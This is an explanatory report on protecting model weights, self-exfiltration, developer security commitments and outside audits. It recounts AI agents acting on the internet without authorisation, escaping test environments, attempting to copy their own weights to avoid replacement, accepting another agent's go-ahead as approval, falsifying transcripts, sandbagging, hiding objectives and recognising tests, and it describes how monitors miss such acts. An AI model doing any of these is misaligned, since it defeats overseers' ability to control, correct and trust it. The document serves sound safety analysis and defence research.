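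The incidents show that an agent can reach the internet while its weights stay where they are. The agents' commands ran on other companies' servers, but every decision came from a model on the developer's hardware, so the developer could stop the agents by refusing to run the model. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the tasks that used the family of models responsible for the incidents and locked the models' weights away. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model. OpenAI found another version from the same family still in use on 29 July, which shows why developers need to track every copy.

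The kind of alarm that might reveal a thief also detected one group of AI agents. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a hacking test. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic has since explained that Mythos 5, one of the models involved, had internet access by design in this test. UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison, the attempts failed and caused no known harm, but the activity had begun on 25 July, three days before the team noticed it. That would have been enough time to move a terabyte over an unrestricted connection.

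### What the developers changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists theft of weights alongside "our own models hacking out of Anthropic systems". Some of Anthropic's new defences apply to both. The company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Most of this work predated the July disclosures. Anthropic had begun a company-wide security effort in April, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

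The company had relied only on the configuration of the environment as a defence in its hacking tests. It now has a classifier that looks for attempts to escape and, when it finds one, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must check before each test that the environment is sealed, and must tell the model which systems it may attack. They must also confirm that the task is possible, since agents that can't solve a problem often look for a solution elsewhere. At OpenAI, the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their main message board.

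OpenAI put two independent layers of network isolation around risky work and added alarms for unusually large transfers. These measures would hinder a spy as well as a model. OpenAI's new training, which rewards models for stopping safely when a task is broken, applies only to models.

### How close models are to copying themselves

There is better public evidence on whether models have the skills to copy themselves than on whether they would use those skills to escape. UK AISI tested the skills separately in April 2025 with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, copying weights, installing a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a more than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the groups, or in nine when counting only the hardest versions of the tasks.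 Models could copy weights that had simple protection, but struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running.

Those models are several generations old, and hacking ability has improved greatly. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had escaped a restricted test environment and gained broad internet access, which it called "a potentially dangerous capability for circumventing our safeguards", as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. Obtaining resources may still be harder. When Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account, it tried several ways to get the money and failed, then found a free email provider that did not ask for a number. A model that can't buy a phone number would struggle to rent a server large enough to run on, though it might use someone else's. OpenAI's agents gained control of dozens of Hugging Face servers.

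In tests, models have occasionally attempted self-exfiltration. In December 2024, OpenAI published results from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception. Apollo gave OpenAI's o1 model a goal and let it find memos about its developers' plan to replace it. In 2% of cases, o1 tried to copy what appeared to be its weights. The files were fake and the situation was contrived, so we can't infer from this figure how often a model would try this in ordinary work.

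Anthropic's newer experiments measure a related tendency, a model's willingness to cross a boundary to finish a task. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a hacking challenge with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They could behave better or worse on a real network.

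According to miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose loss-of-control risks. They published that judgement before the summer's incidents, which make it less convincing about hacking. No public test has shown a current frontier model copying its real weights past a developer's full defences, but a developer whose test did show this would have good reasons not to publish the details.

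### Which defences serve both purposes

| Defence | Against human thieves | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Few, tracked copies | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow interfaces to the weights | Yes | Yes, against copying |
| Output limits | Yes | Yes, against copying but not sabotage |
| Alarms for unusual transfers | Yes | Yes |
| Second approver | Yes | Only if the approver is independent of the model |
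| Vetting and the threat of prison | Yes | No |
| Sealed test environments | Slightly | Yes |
| Monitoring the model's reasoning | Slightly | Yes, but the reasoning can mislead |
| Alignment training | No | Yes |

Gekker and colleagues warn that two-party approval is less reliable when AI agents do the approving, and the Hugging Face attack supports this. One OpenAI agent hesitated because it recognised that it wasn't authorised to run code on the company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, but a developer can't rely on getting an agent that refuses, so a person, or at least a very different model, has to give the approval.

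Monitoring is also harder when the model being monitored can influence the evidence. Anthropic found that one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintained that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors used. RAND recommends keeping records that nobody can edit as a defence against human insiders, and such records are at least as useful against a model.

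Some measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Giving security work to AI agents instead of people can reduce the risk of bribery, but it also gives a misaligned model more opportunities to weaken the defences. Hacking tests help developers prevent misuse, but the 2026 break-ins happened because those tests ran capable models with reduced safeguards and instructions to attack. Using alarms in training can also increase the danger, because a model may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to behave. Anthropic therefore modified its escape classifier for training environments.

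Strict weight security makes theft and self-exfiltration harder, but it can slow the search for misalignment. Under the SL5 standard, researchers who study a model's inner workings would have to work inside an enclave and wait for approval before running each program.

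## How well are the leading developers' weights protected today?

The leading developers try to protect their weights against criminals and business rivals, but by Anthropic's account none of them could reliably stop a determined state. According to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the company's security is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown exploits. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary on the report, highlights Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer currently has the stronger security needed to stop these groups.

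### What the companies promise

The large American developers publish their security promises in safety frameworks. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework, Meta a Frontier AI Framework, and xAI a Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may differ from the ones dated in the table.

| Developer | Attackers covered | When the promise applies | How firm it is |
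|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Most non-state attackers | Once a model could significantly help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Will keep current protections or better; recommends SL4 for more dangerous models but does not promise it |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No classes of attacker named | At "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | Required, but OpenAI may adjust it if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
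| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Those matching SL2 to SL4 | SL2 for help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it | Recommendations for the whole industry; Google's adoption may depend on others |
| Meta (February 2025) | Hackers and thieves in general | At "high" and "critical" risk | At critical risk, as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable |
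| xAI (August 2025) | A "motivated non-state actor" | At all times | Described as already in place |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi K3) | None | Never, since anyone can download the weights | No promise to keep |

Anthropic and Google both use RAND's scale, reserve SL4 for capabilities well beyond helping a novice, and make SL4 depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's promise is harder to judge because readers can't tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

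### Anthropic's four thresholds

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own package of protections against misuse and theft, and is easily confused with SL3, a level on RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists four capability thresholds. For each, it separates what Anthropic thinks every developer should do from what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do.

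| Threshold | Recommended for the whole industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Precautions against opportunistic theft; safeguards that are hard to jailbreak | Keep ASL-3 protections or better |
| A model can replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of these kinds | Security roughly in line with SL4 | Apply ASL-3 protections or better to more uses; advise policymakers |
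| A misaligned model in a high-stakes setting could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Internal restrictions, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in its Risk Reports |
| A model can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Security roughly in line with SL4, plus controls on the most privileged insiders | Ambitious security projects, central records of AI development, alignment tests |

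The third threshold has no security level. A misaligned model inside the company could do damage without moving the weights, so the recommended measures concern what the model may do and how closely people monitor it.

Anthropic tests for the fourth threshold only in AI research. It considers a model to have reached the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Theft would be especially serious at this point because the thief could use the stolen model to build better ones.

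SL4 may not be enough for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers show that theft, even by teams backed by top-tier states, would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. But such a model would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is designed to stop.

Anthropic adds that the right level of security depends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. A trustworthy international agreement could therefore lower the security each developer needs.

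### Why Anthropic no longer promises SL4 by itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its security fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, removed that language, and moved SL4 to its recommendations for the industry.

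The main reason Anthropic gave was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on all the leading developers, so one company's restraint may achieve little. If a careful company paused to improve its security while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company could also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

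Anthropic also admitted that it had expected clearer thresholds and more help from governments. Its models had come close to some thresholds without clearly crossing them, which made it hard to persuade other companies or officials to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, pointed out that the old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause.

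Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the model is safe, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does.
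- If a competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do as well, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic needs to know a great deal about its rivals to tell whether the first two promises apply, and it acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack that information.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the new policy, mainly because dropping the implied pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also thought that if the real problem was collective, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected more harshly that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts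 as one.

Some of this criticism assumes that the old promise was firmer than it was. A footnote in version 2 let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent measures. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, conceded that it had been easy to think the commitment was binding. Williams and Freund eventually came to a more favourable view, preferring honesty about the company's limits to a promise it probably wouldn't keep. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any protection already in place.

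The collective-action argument is more convincing about misuse than about developer control. If Anthropic reaches SL4 and a rival with an equally capable model does not, a spy can steal the rival's model, and Anthropic's expensive security will prevent little misuse. But Anthropic would still keep control of its own model, so its rivals' weak security is a poor reason to give up that benefit.

### How strong the protections are in practice

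Outside estimates often put the leading developers at about SL3. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in early 2025, put its leading company at SL2 and working towards SL3. These are informed guesses, because companies keep the details of their defences secret and nobody has published a test of a leading developer against RAND's full list.

Anthropic's own description of its ASL-3 protections suggests a level near RAND's SL3. Anthropic designed them to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, all of whom are among the attackers that SL3 should withstand. However, SL3 should also withstand insiders with significant access, whom Anthropic's standard leaves out.

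Anthropic excluded these insiders in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 protections. Critics suspected that the company had found it couldn't meet the original wording in time. Anthropic said the biological threat it feared came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a jailbreak that works on almost any request more likely to cause this than a theft, and said few employees could steal the weights anyway. This explanation is reasonable for known kinds of biological weapon, but less so for a model that a foreign state wants, since a state needs to recruit only one employee.

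Anthropic has been strengthening its security since April 2026, when it concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It considered Mythos Preview capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic, its product teams paused most new features, and staff who moved to security work could return to their old jobs only after meeting strict criteria. Most teams had met the criteria by early summer.

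In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of non-binding public goals, Anthropic (2026) plans to complete "a strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centres to the list, because it is building more of its own. Anthropic also writes there that its models could plausibly reach the automated-research threshold as soon as early 2027. It may therefore have a model for which it recommends SL4 several months before it finishes these improvements.

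### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic's models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, two of which also develop leading models. In November 2025 a critic argued that this breached Anthropic's policy, which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. With a senior executive's approval, such a team at a cloud company could get unlimited physical access to the machines running Claude. The critic argued that someone with that access and moderate skill could probably extract the weights, because ordinary data centres do not fully protect data while a chip is using it.

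An Anthropic security executive replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every cloud environment. Another senior employee argued that the policy already excluded the threat, because people at a partner company with authorised access to the weights counted as "insiders". The critic answered that most readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff, and estimated that the broader reading would increase the number of excluded people from perhaps 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Anthropic disputed this, saying that few people at its partners had authorised access and that its own staff outnumbered them.

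Others defended the cloud companies' technology. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that even its most privileged employees can't read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that attackers with physical access to hardware had repeatedly found ways around such protections. Anthropic had published a paper on what data centres would need to withstand physical attacks, which suggested that they did not yet have those defences.

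Neither side thought theft was likely. It would be a serious crime, and a cloud company that stole from a customer could lose many others. The critic estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year, but was mainly concerned about whether Anthropic's promises meant what they appeared to mean.

The critic has the better argument about the wording. A promise to stop corporate spies is much weaker if it excludes the corporations that have the machines. It is harder to judge whether the weights were actually vulnerable, because Anthropic could not publicly describe its arrangements with its partners. Anthropic's February 2026 definition of sophisticated insiders still refers only to their access and does not specify who employs them.

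### The record on thefts

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a leading model's weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks do not contradict this, because in both cases the developer had given someone a copy. The break-ins and unauthorised access of 2026 involved no known theft of weights either.

People have stolen AI secrets other than weights. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres. Ding had copied them over about a year while working there, which shows that a large company can miss a slow theft by an employee.

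The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that criminals find weights hard to steal or sell, since a gang that stole a famous model would probably try to profit from it. It is weaker evidence about states, because a state would probably keep a stolen model secret, and a developer that discovered the theft might not announce it.

The motive for theft may also be growing. The commentary on the August Risk Report describes Anthropic's concern that closing the legitimate routes to a model makes stealing its weights more attractive. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation both have this effect. Developers are also adding data centres at many providers, some with weaker security than others, so a thief has more places to look for a copy.

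### What SL5 would take

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* aims to have SL5, the top security level, ready in 2028 or 2029. Work began in 2026 because a company can change its software fairly quickly but has to plan a secure data centre or a new security chip years in advance. If a developer waits until it needs SL5, its buildings will be unsuitable and the necessary hardware won't exist.

Even the early steps have proved difficult for Anthropic. In February 2026 it set a goal of launching research projects on extreme security. One was a small mock-up of a research environment with isolated networks, a few tightly limited remote connections and matching physical protection. The first phase was due in May, but the company postponed it to September so staff could work on more immediate improvements. It said at the time that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were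 feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

Anthropic had a prototype by October, according to its *Previous goals* (2026). The team had spent most of its effort running real workloads in isolated environments to measure how much these would reduce productivity, and had done little on physical security. Anthropic now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. This is more optimistic than its view in May, though running a finished model is easier to isolate than research, where people constantly change the code.

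Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that companies will need government help to reach SL5. The study described this level as "currently not possible" and said it would probably require assistance from the national security community. A company can't read classified reports on how foreign agencies break into networks or vet its staff as thoroughly as an intelligence service does. A friendly agency could also test the company's defences with attack methods that no private firm has. In return, the government might want influence over how the company uses its models.

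If RAND's most pessimistic interviewees are right about top-priority state operations, SL5 may greatly slow a developer's research and still fail to prevent theft. But imperfect security can be useful, because a state that needs three years and a billion dollars to steal a model may end up with an obsolete one, or decide to spend the money on training its own.

Others question whether SL5 would be worth its cost even if it worked. If open-weight models keep catching up as quickly as they have at hacking, SL5 would limit misuse of each new model for less than a year, but the developer would have to keep paying for it because there would always be a newer model to guard. SL5 makes the most sense for a model that rivals could not soon match, such as one that was rapidly improving its successors.

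A few people see advantages in weak security. A company that expects its weights to leak has less reason to spend $100 billion on a training run, which might slow the race between developers. A rival government could also examine a stolen model to see whether it was dangerous, instead of assuming that it was. But the same leak would give the model to a government that wanted to use it as a weapon, and the developer could never withdraw the copy. Inspections agreed to by both sides would provide reassurance much more safely.

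### Attackers who use AI

RAND based its levels on what human attackers could do in 2024, but AI is making attacks easier. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

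The median cost per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. RAND's lowest class of attacker, the amateur, has a budget of up to $1,000, which would pay for five attempts. An amateur who can pay to use a skilled AI agent no longer fits RAND's assumption that attackers with small budgets have limited skill.

The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real amateur would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards and then avoid a security team. An attacker who breaks into a network must also get the weights out, and a physical cap on outgoing data slows that step regardless of the attacker's skill.

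A developer that was at SL3 in 2024 and hasn't changed its defences may no longer be at SL3, because the attackers that level is meant to stop have improved. If open-weight models continue to lag the leading models by only a few months, criminals could have models with similar hacking ability and no safeguards during 2027. Anthropic expects attackers to benefit faster than defenders, according to the commentary on its August report.

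Developers have an advantage over attackers because they can use their newest model to search their own systems for security holes before anyone else has access to the model. Anthropic has done this with the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. People still have to fix the holes and check that the fixes work.

### What the law requires

American and European law now require some protection for weights, but neither specifies a security level (SL). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to fine them for violating the Act since August 2026.

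The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta refused. A developer that signs must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outside criminals and insiders. It must keep a register of every place that holds the weights, encrypt them in storage and in transit, and restrict access to them. It must also report a serious security breach, including a model copying itself out, to the EU's AI Office within five days.

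The code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption makes sense for preventing misuse but less sense for preserving the developer's control of its own copies.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The developer can choose its own level of security, but it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its published promises, which makes vague promises legally safer than specific ones.

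California's SB 53 generally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign agency could steal a developer's best model and that provision would not require the developer to report it. As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Anthropic (2026) proposes legislation that would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt.

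## What can outsiders not check when only the developer holds the weights?

Securing a model's weights against thieves also prevents independent researchers from examining its inner workings. A university group, government institute or auditing firm can usually send requests to a hosted model and read its answers. To see more, they have to ask the developer, which may not want them to find problems.

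### Grades of access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full case that rigorous audits require more than a model's outputs. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and study outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model and inspect its weights and activations (the numbers passed between its layers as it runs). Grey-box access is anything in between. Casper and colleagues also described "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. The table splits these categories into six grades.

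| What the outsider gets | An alignment question it can answer | One it can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Does the model misbehave on the requests we tried? | Would it behave the same way if it didn't suspect a test? |
| Token probabilities | How close did the model come to giving a different answer? | Why was the other answer likely? |
| Fine-tuning | Does a little training bring out an ability the model didn't show? | Was the model hiding that ability, or did it learn something new? |
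| Reading activations | Did the model internally treat the situation as a test? | Did that change what it did? |
| Full weights | Does the behaviour disappear if we alter its suspected internal cause? | Who put the behaviour there, and did they mean to? |
| Training data and records | Did anyone train the model on examples of the behaviour? | What did the model actually learn from them? |

A researcher with the full weights can do everything in the first five rows but may know nothing about the training data, while an auditor with only the records can't test the model. Most of these grades of access don't require the outsider to hold a copy of the weights, but the developer has to build a safe way to provide the deeper ones.

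Auditors don't use the names for the grades of access consistently. Casper and colleagues treat fine-tuning as white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box. Someone reading about a "grey-box audit" therefore can't tell exactly what the auditors could do unless they list it, which is one reason Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to disclose their access and methods.

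### What outputs can miss

A model can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a clean test result may only mean that the testers never tried the prompt that triggers a fault. This matters most for faults with rare triggers. An auditor with the weights can search for faults more efficiently, because an algorithm can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. An auditor with only the outputs has to guess those changes or estimate them from a large number of requests.

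Several systems shape the outputs, so an outsider often can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter that wouldn't protect the model if its weights were stolen. A developer that knows the tests in advance can also train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying flaw.

Casper and colleagues used sycophancy to illustrate the advantage of internal access. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tailors its answers to a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can have simulated users state different views and compare the answers, but a topic the auditor hasn't tested might still reveal a bias. With white-box access, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information.

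In practice the result would rarely be so clear. A capable model almost certainly encodes a user's stated politics, so the classifier would succeed. The auditor would still have to find out whether that information affects the answers. If the classifier did fail, the cause might be a flaw in the classifier. Internal access gives the auditor more kinds of evidence, but the auditor still has to interpret it.

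*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to black-box testing. It argues that an informative audit needs at least this level of access. It also argues that black-box testing is useful because the same test works on models with different designs, the testing carries less risk than testing with deeper access, and it examines how the system behaves in use. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

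*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) ties the access auditors need to how confident they want to be. At the lowest of its four levels, auditors spend a few weeks with API access and limited private information. The second level takes months and requires grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews. At the third, auditors have white-box access over several years and may examine any area of concern.

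Outsiders often lack even good black-box access. *Expanding External Access* points out that the safeguards on a released model can hide how capable it is, and that limits on the number of requests may leave evaluators with too few results to draw conclusions. It recommends letting evaluators read the model's written reasoning, which can help show whether the model was unable or unwilling to do a task.

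### Four teams look for a hidden objective

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a model's concealed aim. Developers who train a model on human feedback often use a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. Reward models have systematic biases, and the researchers trained a language model to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the language model without knowing what was wrong with it.

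*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts an exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. The three successful teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send requests and read the answers. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data and using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features that people can often recognise. Some also used prompting tricks, such as getting the model to write the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing in another role.

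The experiment supports the case for deeper access, but only one team worked without it, and another team might have done better with the same limited access. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the overall result doesn't show which mattered more. The researchers had also taught the model about the biases through written documents, which made a search of the data unusually likely to reveal the answer. A real misaligned goal might not come from such documents.

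### What later experiments add

Two later studies found that auditors can fail even with deep access. UK AISI and its partners ran an auditing game to test whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do (Taylor, Black and colleagues, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

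In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that check the activations for signs of deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. They relied too much on transcripts, where the odd habits looked suspicious. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger across many tests, but the odd habits caused false alarms in the probes too.

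In the second phase the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They still judged only two of the five correctly, but they found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full ability. The same training sometimes improved the honest models, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need that proof. Fine-tuning access might therefore be enough, and a developer can provide it without handing over the weights.

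*AuditBench* replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that researchers could repeat the experiment many times. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. The agent, which used Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

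With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The most successful tools, which had a helper model write many varied prompts, raised the success rate to between 52% and 58% without looking inside the model. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly against confessing. One technique that altered the model's activations to make it more honest cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the models admitted to faults they didn't have.

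An ordinary customer couldn't use *AuditBench*'s best black-box tools on many hosted models, so this is a weaker argument against white-box access than it looks. The tools let the agent write the start of the model's answer, have the model continue raw text, or have it write the user's side of the conversation. Customers who can only chat are closer to the 35.5% result. Developers could improve outside audits considerably by allowing this kind of prompting, without revealing anything about the weights.

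The agent may also have used difficult tools poorly. It could have a model continue raw text, but it never tried this in two-thirds of investigations. When internal features related to programming contests revealed a model's fault, the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. A human specialist might do better. But on the hardest group of models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, so neither kind of access is yet a dependable way to find a well-hidden fault.

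The need to find faults today is therefore a weaker argument for internal access than the 2025 game suggests. A stronger argument is that researchers need access to improve the methods, because they can't learn to interpret the activations of a frontier model that they aren't allowed to see.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which makes their good behaviour less informative. In 96% of episodes in UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

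The 96% is not the share of tests that the model gamed, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it isn't, or behave the same way regardless. But OpenAI reports that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests. It also found that reasoning about being tested increased in its o3 and newer models during training meant to improve their capabilities. If that continues, developers may unintentionally make their models harder to test.

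A test can be much less informative if a misaligned model can recognise it. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model always passes the test, while a misaligned one passes 20% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test. If the model can't recognise the test, a pass should lower the auditor's estimate from 10% to about 2%. Now suppose a misaligned model recognises the test 90% of the time and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 92% of the time, and a pass should lower the estimate only to about 9%.

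UK AISI's researchers concluded that evaluators should treat misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model claims to think nothing is real (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They had investigated why Mythos 5 attacked real people outside the task during the July 2026 incident. The model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

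Newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as better training and greater awareness of evaluation. Either would lead to fewer attacks in a test, so counting attacks can't settle the dispute. Someone who could read the model's activations might compare cases where it internally treated the situation as a test with cases where it didn't. If they could also change the activations, they might suppress the model's recognition that it was being tested and see whether the attacks came back.

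Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal states examine transcripts from its automated behavioural audit. In 43% of them, the investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers can't tell whether it made Mythos 5.2 look safer than it is, or by how much. Outsiders who can't look inside the model can't produce that estimate themselves.

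Reading a model's written reasoning partly substitutes for reading its activations, but it is becoming less reliable. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor models were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

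Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI's account of *deployment simulation* explains how the company removes the original answers from recent user conversations and tests models on what remains. Because the requests are genuine, a model is less likely to recognise the test. Outside auditors rarely have recent conversations from the same service, so this remedy also depends on data that the developer holds.

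### Can open-weight models stand in for closed ones?

Outsiders without access to a closed model's weights can study an open-weight model instead. They can read its activations, retrain it and publish the altered version for others to check, without asking permission. Taylor and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B for their sandbagging models, and *AuditBench* used it for its main results. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the hidden-objective model from the 2025 game using the same base model. The new model also concealed its objective from automated attempts to expose it, and anyone can download the model and its training data.

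Some findings from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues noted that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using the weights of open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Methods can transfer too. The researchers who ran the hidden-objective game reported that its techniques had informed later audits of production models. These are good reasons to think that outsiders can discover kinds of weakness and invent useful tools without the weights of frontier models.

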